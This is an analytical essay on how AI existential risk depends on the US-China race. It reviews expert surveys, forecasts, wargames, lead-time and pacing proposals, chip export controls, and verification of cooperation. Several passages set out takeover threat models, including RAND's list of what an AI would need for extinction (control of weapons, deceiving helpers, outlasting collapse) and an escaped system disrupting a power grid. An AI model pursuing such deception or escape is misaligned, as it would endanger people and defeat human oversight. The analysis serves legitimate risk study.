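How much risk a rival adds also depends on what everyone else does. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a standard national security formula in which risk is the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. To use invented numbers, if there is a 20% chance that someone attempts a devastating attack with AI, a 10% chance that defences fail, and a 5% chance that the damage is then permanent, the existential risk is 0.1%. If a rival's open-weight releases double the chance of an attempt, the risk rises by 0.1 percentage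 points. If better defences had already halved the chance of failure, the same releases would add only 0.05 points.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Of the 2,778 experts surveyed in 2023 about when AI would outperform people, 1,321 also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures.

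Other participants estimated the chance of the same outcome happening specifically because people could not control AI, and their median was higher, at 10%. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the difference probably comes from how people react to the wording of the question.

Estimates depend even more on who answers. When the audience at a public Harvard event answered a similar question beforehand, the mean was 50.5%. People who choose to attend an event on AI and extinction are probably more worried than most, but the slightly different wording and AI's considerable progress since 2023 may also have affected the result.

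The MIT study of 272 experts mentioned earlier comes closer to estimating a difference, because its participants judged two futures. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if business continued as usual, but only five if practical safety measures were in place. The study's examples of a catastrophic result were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single hurricane can cause losses that large. But researchers could use the same method for rival states by replacing the safety measures with a different Chinese development path.

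Some individuals give much higher figures. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's estimate is conditional on what governments do, not on which country leads. Without a matching figure for a slowdown, readers can't tell how much difference he thinks one would make.

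### A survey of national security experts

In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed people closer to the decisions. It sent 350 invitations through professional networks, and 111 people completed the questionnaire between 30 April and 15 July. All were based in the United States, and 87% had worked for the US government. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, paid for the work. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) warns that the sample may contain too many people who already considered AI an important policy issue.

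The survey defined a catastrophe as AI killing at least 10 million people. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of this by 2050, and the full results show that 26% put the chance at 10% or more. Humanity would almost certainly recover from 10 million deaths, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set their threshold for a catastrophe at 100 million. Most survey respondents put the chance of AI causing extinction within 50 years below 1%.

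They were far more worried about control. Their median estimate was a 33% chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. The press release could be read as claiming that a third of respondents expected this, which is a different claim. The gap between 33% for loss of control and less than 1% for extinction is strange. Perhaps respondents expected people to survive under AI they could not control, or many took "outside human control" to mean something milder, such as a few escaped programs. If people survived but could never regain control, that could still be an existential catastrophe, and a question about extinction would not measure that risk.

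The headline result is that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the limit they would accept for pursuing American leadership in AI. That is about 34 of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions. Roughly 25 chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit. The other nine chose the same range for both, and some of them may have thought the risk was below their limit. For example, someone who chose "1% to under 5%" twice might think the risk is 2% and accept 4%.

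A bigger problem with using the 61% as an argument against American leadership is that the answers don't show whether respondents thought giving up the lead would reduce the risk. Respondents set a limit on the risk worth taking for that leadership, but they estimated the risk from AI everywhere, including China. Suppose a respondent's estimate is 8% and her limit is 5%. If giving up the lead would reduce the risk to 3%, she has a strong reason to give it up. But if Chinese companies carried on and the risk stayed at 8%, giving up the lead would achieve nothing.

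When asked directly about the rivalry, 54% of respondents thought that AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China. This result doesn't show how large the increase would be. A similar survey in Beijing might find the same level of worry about catastrophe but very different opinions about who was causing the risk.

### Forecasting panels

Forecasting panels try to improve on ordinary surveys by choosing people with good records and having them explain their reasoning. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier prediction contests, and 80 experts on specific risks. They exchanged arguments for months and were rewarded for persuading one another. At the end, the median superforecaster estimated a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert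 estimated 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median estimates were about 2% and 12%.

People who forecast elections and oil prices well may not forecast AI as well. The superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This does not prove that the superforecasters also underestimated the danger, since someone can expect rapid progress and still think people will manage it. The institute later found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

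Researchers cannot score a forecast of human extinction in the usual way. No one will be left to check it if extinction happens, and if it doesn't, forecasts of 3% and 0.38% will both look reasonable.

### Doubts about the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and astronomers can use physics to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. But there are no past cases of extinction caused by AI, and no accepted theory for predicting it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that history offers useful lessons but think it cannot justify a percentage that governments should act on.

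According to *Dark Speculation*, a 2025 paper, a more basic problem than uncertainty about how likely each possible disaster is, is that nobody can list all the disasters advanced AI could cause. The paper recommends inventing harmful scenarios systematically, so that analysts at least have something definite to assess.

Another approach is to report how much is unknown. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends using two numbers instead of one. "Belief" is how far the evidence supports a claim, and "plausibility" is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. The brief gives the example of a die with one face showing a star, two showing something else, and three hidden. The belief that the die will land on a star is 1/6, because only one face certainly has one. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three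 hidden faces might have stars too.

An analyst could apply the same method to the claim that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than an American one. If 20% of the weight of evidence supported the claim, 10% counted against it and 70% did neither, belief would be 20% and plausibility 90%. A single probability of 55%, the midpoint, would not show that most of the evidence favored neither side.

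Critics are right that small differences between these estimates mean very little. But a government deciding whether to restrict chip exports has to assume something about the danger, whether or not it writes the assumption down. A rough estimate published with its reasoning is at least easier to challenge than an unstated assumption.

### Physical routes to extinction

Some researchers leave probabilities aside and ask what it would take to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they examined three routes:

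- **Nuclear weapons.** They judged that an AI that launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would probably still leave survivors. Even if it aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.
- **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the species. But several engineered pathogens together could probably kill almost everyone they reached. The AI would then have to find the communities that had isolated themselves.
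- **Greenhouse gases.** Ordinary climate change would leave somewhere to live, perhaps near the poles. Some industrial gases are far more powerful than carbon dioxide, however, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The world makes a greater weight of plastic every year.

The RAND team concluded that an AI would have to do four things to cause human extinction: adopt it as a goal, gain control of the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep itself running after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks none of these scenarios could happen by accident, but that someone might build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

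Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control would not need to hurry. It could order some people to make weapons for use against the rest, and could take as long as it liked to find the survivors. This is a good objection to treating the scattered human population as a lasting protection, but it assumes that the AI has already completed the hardest step, taking control.

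Vermeer's team asked whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, so their work gives no probability. It still helps in assessing rivals because it identifies factors that states control. For example, any government, rival or not, that kept inspectors out of its chemical plants would make the third route easier to hide.

The study left out catastrophes with survivors and concentrated on deliberate destruction. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that research on existential risk should also cover the kind of gradual collapse described earlier. Surveys that ask about one event with a certain number of deaths also miss gradual collapse. If disinformation, cyberattacks and economic disruption weakened institutions for 20 years before a war destroyed them, respondents might reasonably disagree about whether AI was the cause.

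### Historical comparisons

Estimates based on history vary widely with the cases chosen. The political scientist Graham Allison studied 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and counted 12 that ended in war. That would suggest a 75% chance of war between the United States and China. But since 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power, no conflict between nuclear-armed states has turned into a nuclear war. If the chance of nuclear war had been 4% every year, the odds of avoiding one for those 77 years would have been about one in 23. The yearly chance was therefore probably lower, but it could easily have been 1%, which would add up to about 22% over the next 25 years.

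Neither set of cases includes a country that expected its rival to build superintelligence. The Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask which historical cases a proposal relies on, even when its supporters do not mention any. People who compare AI to the atomic bomb tend to expect a race with a winner, while those who compare it to electricity expect slow adoption in many countries.

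Researchers can use the length of time humans have survived to set a rough upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural dangers. People have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk had been 1 in 67,000 every year, they would have had only about a 5% chance of lasting that long, so the natural risk was probably lower. This method can't be used to estimate the risk from AI, which has existed for only a few decades. Even for natural dangers, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because any people who study their past must have survived it. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, also points out that some past cataclysms might have wiped people out if they had happened in our time.

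### Exercises and games

Scenarios can help people notice possibilities they had overlooked. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes eight possible worlds with AGI, which differ in who gains power. The number of scenarios doesn't show how likely each one is. Adding detail can also make a scenario seem more likely, even though each added detail is another thing that might not happen.

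RAND has also run exercises in which participants advise an American president during an AI crisis. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of one exercise, Two Moonshots, in *Infinite Potential*. Participants first received intelligence that China's leaders had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted the government's support.

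Participants who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American AI or slowing China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing. Believing in a first-mover advantage also led people to favour a more aggressive response that would have to bypass the government's normal procedures. Since participants disagreed about whether such an advantage would last, they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly.

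Participants' recommendations depended heavily on what they already believed, and the exercise could not test whether those beliefs were true. It also began with a type of Chinese crash programme for which there is no public evidence. Rich Girven of RAND describes the exercises as a way to learn how people reason about AGI when technology moves faster than they can understand it. That reasoning is relevant to the danger of war, which depends on what leaders believe, but the exercises do not provide a probability of catastrophe.

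In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the development of advanced AI, players usually form four teams that represent technology companies and governments such as those of China and the United States. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), the game's developers found that the companies generally end up racing, and often neglect safety internally while stressing it to governments. Governments that think they are losing sometimes turn to military action to stop whoever is ahead. But the game has a similar limit, because its designers built it around conditions that resemble a race, so it is not surprising that players race. Real leaders would also have much more to lose than players do.

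Games could provide better evidence about rivals if organisers changed one thing at a time. They could choose at random whether China or the United States started ahead, and whether the lead was two months or two years. Comparing the groups would then show how each change affected the players, but not how it would affect the AI.

### Estimates that depend on which country leads

Hardly anyone has published an estimate of how existential risk depends on which country leads in AI. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) observes that even the broader effect of AGI on US-China competition has had comparatively little rigorous study. In one of the few attempts at a number, a participant in an online discussion tentatively attributed about two-fifths of the harm from a Chinese victory to a greater risk of misaligned AI taking over, and three-fifths to a worse future if no takeover occurred. The participant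 did not estimate the total harm.

The same participant noticed a confounding problem in the question. China is most likely to lead in worlds where the two countries are close together, and a close race may be dangerous whoever is ahead. An observer could therefore blame China's lead for danger that comes from the closeness of the race. Similarly, people in hospital are more likely to die than people at home, but largely because they are already ill, so sending them home would not save them. Formal models, including the one from RAND, explain why closeness might matter but do not measure how much it does.

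The table below uses invented numbers to show how misleading the simple comparison can be. The average in each row weights the risks in close races and wide leads by how often each occurs.

| Leader | Risk in a close race | Risk with a wide lead | Share of worlds with a close race | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20% | 10% | 30% | 13% |
| China | 18% | 8% | 90% | 17% |

A Chinese lead appears four percentage points more dangerous than an American one, but it is two points safer when the races are equally close. If half of the worlds in each row had a close race, the average risk would be 15% for an American lead and 13% for a Chinese one. In reality, a Chinese lead might be the more dangerous one, but we can't determine this from an estimate that specifies only the leader. A Chinese analyst could make the opposite mistake by comparing today's narrow American lead with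 an imagined world in which China was comfortably ahead.

Whether researchers should hold constant how close the race is depends on what they want to estimate. To find out whether China's developers and leaders are more dangerous than America's, they should compare equally close races. But an estimate of how much Chinese progress adds to the risk should include the effect of a closer race, because Chinese progress helps narrow the gap. Part of that added risk may come from American laboratories that hurry to stay ahead.

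Besides closeness, the timing of AGI and the reason for China's lead are also confounders. China would probably need several years to overtake the United States, so scenarios in which it leads may be ones where AGI arrives later and safety research has had more time. That would make a Chinese lead look safer than it is. China might also lead because it stole an American model, because a war over Taiwan cut off America's chip supply, or because Congress stopped American companies from training new models. Each of these scenarios would have its own dangers, most of which would have little to do with how Chinese engineers work.

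Governments seldom choose which country leads. Another participant in the online discussion suggested that they more often choose whether China reaches AGI six to twelve months after the United States or three to six months after. An estimate for a government considering export controls should compare scenarios like these and include any effects of the controls themselves, such as greater hostility from the Chinese government.

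Researchers could collect such estimates with existing methods. They would ask each expert for the chance of an existential catastrophe, assuming a given arrival date for AGI, a given country that builds it first and a given number of months before the other country catches up. Two possible leaders and two possible gaps make only four questions. The answers would still be guesses, but they would show whether an expert who fears a Chinese lead is worried about China or about a close race.

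## Whether staying ahead of the rival lowers the risk

People who fear a close race sometimes conclude that their own country should get far ahead. A careful state with a two-year lead can stop for a year to study a system that worries it and still finish first, while a state with a two-month lead can barely stop at all. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in 2024. He also expected China to accept a deal once an American victory was certain, because it would gain nothing by continuing to race.

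Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) similarly argues that a close race would weaken both testing and regulation. The company expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States has a large advantage. The basic race model partly supports this argument, since its leading team takes more precautions as its lead grows.

The argument assumes that the leader is more careful than its rival. It also has three further premises:

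- The lead is long enough for the safety work that remains.
- The leader will spend its lead on that work.
- Trying to get ahead does not use up the time it is meant to gain, or provoke the rival.

### How much time the lead provides

In 2026 tests, the American lead was roughly 4 to 8 months. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a slightly higher figure in November, writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

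Researchers disagree about how much time safety work needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The present lead is shorter than Lifland's estimate and probably shorter than Amodei's.

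Anthropic thinks the lead could grow to between 12 and 24 months by 2028 if the United States tightened its chip controls and stopped distillation. That might satisfy Amodei, but it would come too late if the most dangerous year was 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term means AI so good that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones.

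The lead may also be less secure than it looks. In July, Anthropic said that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap through distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal model weights or research secrets overnight. The best use of the first few months of the lead might therefore be to protect the rest of it.

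Parrack, who writes for Forethought, is nevertheless optimistic, because he thinks the important lead is in computing power. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much as China. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which he thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast. If so, American companies could give up a few months for safety work and later regain them.

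Parrack's figures also suggest that the United States could slow its research without falling behind in the use of AI. If China has 10 units of computing power and puts five into research, the United States can match that with five of its 90 units and have 85 left for other purposes, 17 times China's remaining five. But Parrack admits that the advantage would shrink if China pooled its computing power and American companies did not, or if export controls failed. Computing power also can't make up for a stolen algorithm that works far better than anything the leader has released.

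### Whether the leader would spend its lead

Anthropic provided a small test in November, when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay "very substantial". Amodei thinks 6 to 12 months separate American and Chinese models, so six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that gap.

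Lifland estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can use better methods in the training run when it starts. The estimate does not include any gain in safety. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, it will have made a real improvement while losing very little time. But alignment researchers will not have much more time before dangerous AI arrives.

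Some people doubt that the delay slowed Anthropic's progress. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a pretraining run and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot tell. Another reader noted that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain as part of the normal schedule.

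The lead of six to twelve months also belongs to the United States as a whole rather than to Anthropic. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic stopped for half a year, its American competitors would pass it long before China did. Only the American government, or the companies acting together, could use the national lead to pause development.

For this reason, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law for all frontier companies. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside each company. It would also limit how fast AI builds better AI, and pace the development of the most advanced models more generally. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version.

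Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time waiting periods would gain. They explain that the delay is modest because companies would continue their research with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of computing power that companies can use for research on new capabilities. In their example, a company cuts this share from 64% to 19% and uses more of its chips to serve customers and study safety.

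| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months to fully automated AI research (Lifland); 126 days to superintelligence with a 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) |
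| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About 1 year to an intelligence explosion (Larsen and Dean) |

These estimates are not independent, because the AI Futures Project published most of them and Gould and Bostock used its model. They also assume that companies apply each waiting period to every new model, whereas Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Even so, by these estimates a waiting period would provide little of Amodei's "extra year or two". A delay of 126 days, about four months, would use up half to all of a lead of four to eight months. The computing cap would use up more than the whole lead, unless China slowed down too or American companies could use their advantage in chips. Chinese progress would probably slow somewhat, because Chinese companies learn from American models.

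It is unclear whether the American government would accept such a law. The White House has encouraged the industry to admit independent evaluators. But President Trump wants to keep the American lead, and a government that thinks the winner takes everything has little reason to give up part of its lead, however large.

Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A reader of StanislavKrym's post defends this position by arguing that a company should not stop on its own if it thinks the chance of a good outcome is 80% when it builds AI quickly and 60% when a competitor does. That argument holds if the company's estimates are right. But every company can believe that it is the most careful, and if they all act on that belief, none will stop.

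### Speeding up and slowing the rival

Rendall and colleagues report that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Accelerating American innovation affects safety very differently from slowing rivals.

In an example with invented numbers, state A could build a dangerous system in 24 months and state B in 32 months. If A works faster and saves six months, B saves four by learning from A's products and publications. Alternatively, A could keep its pace and use export controls to delay B by six months.

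| Policy | A could build the system in | B could build it in | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 24 months | 32 months | 8 months |
| A speeds up | 18 months | 28 months | 10 months |
| A slows B | 24 months | 38 months | 14 months |

Speeding up lengthens A's lead by two months, but it also lets B build the system four months sooner, which leaves everyone, including A, less time to prepare. A could use the longer lead to study the finished system, which may teach researchers more than weaker ones can. Slowing B also lengthens A's lead, and it gives everyone more time, provided that A does not respond by rushing.

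Anthropic hopes that its example will make other companies more careful, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He thinks this works best if Anthropic is in front, but acknowledges that being ahead also "accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the company is encouraging two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a poor trade-off because he thinks even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate.

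### What chip controls have achieved

The United States tries to slow China mainly through export controls. Testifying for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Within a week, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. In Part 2, Amodei asks Congress to pass three bills that would tighten the controls.

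Chinese companies say that the shortage of chips hurts them. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories call it a main constraint on their progress, and that one executive at a large cloud company called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". Moonshot is also reportedly worried about losing its overseas computing power.

Years of controls have not clearly widened the gap between the best American and Chinese models. The gap in the 2026 tests was close to the average for 2023 to 2025. The controls may have prevented China from catching up, or their effects may take years to appear because companies can keep using the chips they already have. Their effects are also hard to separate from those of distillation. Anthropic expects tighter controls to give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, but it has a commercial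 interest in weaker Chinese competitors.

Some critics of chip export controls argue that they encourage China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips years before the controls began. That spending means the controls didn't start China's effort, though they may have made it more urgent.

Controls can also increase hostility. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that American efforts to slow Chinese AI could trigger a conflict and prevent agreement on global safety rules. Amodei's September essay called for coordination with China but also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. China's commerce ministry condemned the essay within two days, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

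Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, which would make it harder for the United States to bargain from strength. The American lead could still help in negotiations if the United States offered to limit itself too, or to relax its controls in return for Chinese restraint. China would have little reason to agree if the United States promised to slow down only while it stayed ahead.

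The argument for leading applies differently to China than to the United States. A Chinese official might think that American laboratories are careless and want China to overtake them. But as long as China is behind, its progress shortens the lead that American companies could use to work on safety. To gain a lead of its own, China would first have to go through a close race, which is the situation that leading is meant to avoid.

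### An illustrative comparison

A simple calculation with invented probabilities shows when racing could still be worth the risk. Nobody has reliable figures to use instead.

In this example, losing control of AI is equivalent to extinction, and there is a 10% chance of it happening if a country holds back. If people keep control, the rival has a 40% chance of leading, and a leading rival has a 25% chance of gaining permanent domination. The overall chance of domination is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 9%.

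If the country races, the chance of losing control rises to 15%, but the chance that the rival leads falls to 20%. The overall chance of domination is then 0.85 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 4.25%.

Racing adds five percentage points of risk from loss of control and removes 4.75 points of risk from domination. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad domination would be compared with extinction. If it is a fraction *w* as bad, the expected harm is:

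- 0.10 + 0.09*w* if the country holds back
- 0.15 + 0.0425*w* if it races

Racing is better only if *w* is more than about 1.05, so domination would have to be slightly worse than extinction. If racing raises the chance of losing control only to 12%, the threshold falls to about 0.43. At that threshold, someone who thinks a world under the rival's permanent rule would keep 60% of its potential value (*w* = 0.4) would still hold back, while someone who thinks it would keep only 5% (*w* = 0.95) would race.

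The answer also depends on how much racing improves the country's chance of leading. If the rival speeds up in response and its chance of leading falls only to 30%, the two thresholds rise to about 1.90 and 0.83. They fall to about 0.53 and 0.22 if a rival in the lead has a 50% chance of gaining permanent domination instead of 25%.

The calculation leaves out domination by the country that races, which someone living elsewhere might fear as much as domination by the rival. If whichever country led had a 25% chance of gaining permanent control, racing would reduce the total chance of domination only from 22.5% to about 21%, because people would lose control of AI more often. A person who feared both outcomes equally would therefore gain nothing from racing to change the winner.

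Slowing the rival looks better in this calculation. If export controls reduced the rival's chance of leading to 20% and left the chance of loss of control at 10%, they would be worthwhile for anyone who gave domination any weight. But if they also added a one-point risk of a war as bad as extinction, they would be worthwhile only for someone who gave domination a weight *w* of more than about 0.22. The comparison is therefore sensitive to small side effects that no survey or model can measure reliably.

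### Preparing for any outcome

The United States could also try to make the result of the contest less important. Frelinger and Mueller propose this in their AGI Rideout strategy, published by RAND in April 2026. Their goal is for the United States to avoid disaster whichever country is ahead and however quickly AI develops, and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race to AGI or restrict its pace. They recommend making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, so that a rival would gain less by using them.

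In a second RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) applies similar reasoning to the economy. He expects damaging accidents to become a normal part of using AI, because companies are adding unpredictable systems to already complicated networks. He compares developing AGI to a sprint and using it afterwards to a marathon. A country that loses the sprint could do better in the marathon if it suffered less from accidents and misuse.

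To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose country A starts using advanced AI two years before country B. Each gains 100 a year from it, but A loses 40 a year to accidents and attacks while B loses only 10. Six years after A starts, A's total gain is 6 × 60, or 360, and B's is 4 × 90, also 360, and B is ahead from then on.

Unlike racing, resilience does not require a country to know whether its rival is racing, and it remains useful if the rival wins. It also threatens the rival less than an attempt to dominate would, and China could adopt the same strategy without making Americans less safe. In the comparison above, a leading rival had a 25% chance of gaining permanent domination. If better defences reduced that chance to 10%, racing would be worthwhile only if *w* was more than about 2.6. Even if racing raised the chance of losing control only to 12%, the threshold for *w* would be about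 1.09.

Resilience measures such as backup power and secure networks would help a country survive many failures, but they would probably not stop a superintelligent system that had escaped control. They also would not give researchers more time to solve alignment before someone built superintelligence. Jackson is mainly concerned with accidents far smaller than a global catastrophe, and Frelinger and Mueller do not propose changing the pace of AI development.

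## Whether cooperation between rivals lowers the risk

A country can prepare for AI accidents on its own, but it gains little extra time for safety research if its rival keeps going. Two rivals that slowed down together would gain more. The argument that they should cooperate has three premises:

- Both states would lose from human extinction or a nuclear war.
- Some measures would make these disasters less likely without helping either state dominate the other.
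- Each state could check well enough that the other was complying.

If all three are true, cooperation is in both states' interest, even if they remain rivals in everything else.

Few people dispute the first premise, but it covers only the dangers that the two states share. A government that expected to rule the world, for example, would not count domination as a loss. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps says that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Good verification may be enough to reassure the two states if they are in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would also need penalties for cheating.

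### What each form of cooperation could prevent

| Form of cooperation | Danger it could reduce | Danger it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | War through misunderstanding, slow response to an escaped system | Whatever caused the incident |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Accidental nuclear war | Deliberate nuclear attack |
| Shared safety research | Accidents in either state's laboratories | Domination by a state whose AI obeys it |
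| Common testing | Reckless releases, cutting corners to keep up | Faults that the tests miss |
| Limits on training | Loss of control, a sudden shift in power | Misuse of existing models |
| Joint project | A race between its members | Abuse of power by whoever runs it |

A hotline would be most useful when nobody knew who was responsible for an incident. Suppose an escaped American system shut down part of China's power grid during a crisis over Taiwan. Chinese leaders might take this for an attack. In a quick call, American officials could explain what had happened and tell Chinese engineers how to recognise and remove the system. But the call would help only if the Chinese believed them, and they might not, because a real attacker would also claim to have had an accident.

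Hotlines and human control of nuclear launch fit the second premise well, because neither gives one side much of an advantage. Safety research is a harder case. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, was developed partly to make AI follow human wishes. It then helped turn raw language models into commercial chatbots, which brought the industry more money and sped up its work. Safety tests can also spread dangerous knowledge, because a detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen contains some of what an attacker would need to know. Governments could share their testing methods and results but keep the most sensitive test questions secret.

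Limits on training always favour someone. If a treaty banned training runs above a fixed size, Chinese developers could catch up while American developers were held at the limit. If it let each state use computing power in proportion to what it already had, the United States would stay ahead while the treaty lasted. Negotiators would have to settle on something in between, or one side would have to compensate the other, perhaps with access to chips.

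### What inspectors would measure

Training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors could therefore look for several things, though a state could try to hide each of them:

- **Chips.** Manufacturers' and customers' records show where most chips went. A state could smuggle chips, or leave some of its own factories' output out of the count.
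- **Data centres.** Satellites can spot large buildings with heavy cooling equipment, and inspectors can visit them. A state could build underground or spread its chips among many small sites.
- **Energy use.** With cooling, an advanced chip uses more than a kilowatt, so 100,000 of them need over 100 megawatts, enough for a small city. A state could put them next to a dam, or inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity.
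- **Training runs.** Devices attached to chips could record how much data they exchange. Training usually requires many chips to exchange data constantly, while answering users' questions requires much less. But reinforcement learning consists largely of a model answering questions, so a cheat could pass off some training as ordinary use.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that states could eventually combine six largely independent approaches to verify compliance. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and the rest on people, including whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, acknowledge that many of the ideal tools are not yet technically feasible, but argue that physical inspections of data centres can often replace them. A treaty signed soon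 would therefore need more intrusive inspections than a later one, even though the two governments would trust each other less than they might after years of compliance.

Weapons are harder to check than data centres. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI-enabled devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. A software setting may be the only difference between a drone that waits for human approval and one that doesn't, and no army wants a rival's inspectors reading its software.

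### How better algorithms weaken the limits

A limit on computing power restrains AI less and less as researchers find more efficient methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. After four years, a run at the limit would produce a model that would have needed 81 (3⁴) times as much computing when the treaty began. To keep models from becoming more capable, the parties would have to lower the limit to about 1.2 × 10²² operations.

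Secret projects would also benefit from better training methods. If a hidden data centre needed nine years to train a dangerous model with the methods available when the treaty began, it would need only one year with the methods available two years later. Inspectors could safely ignore small sites at first, but they would soon have to find them all.

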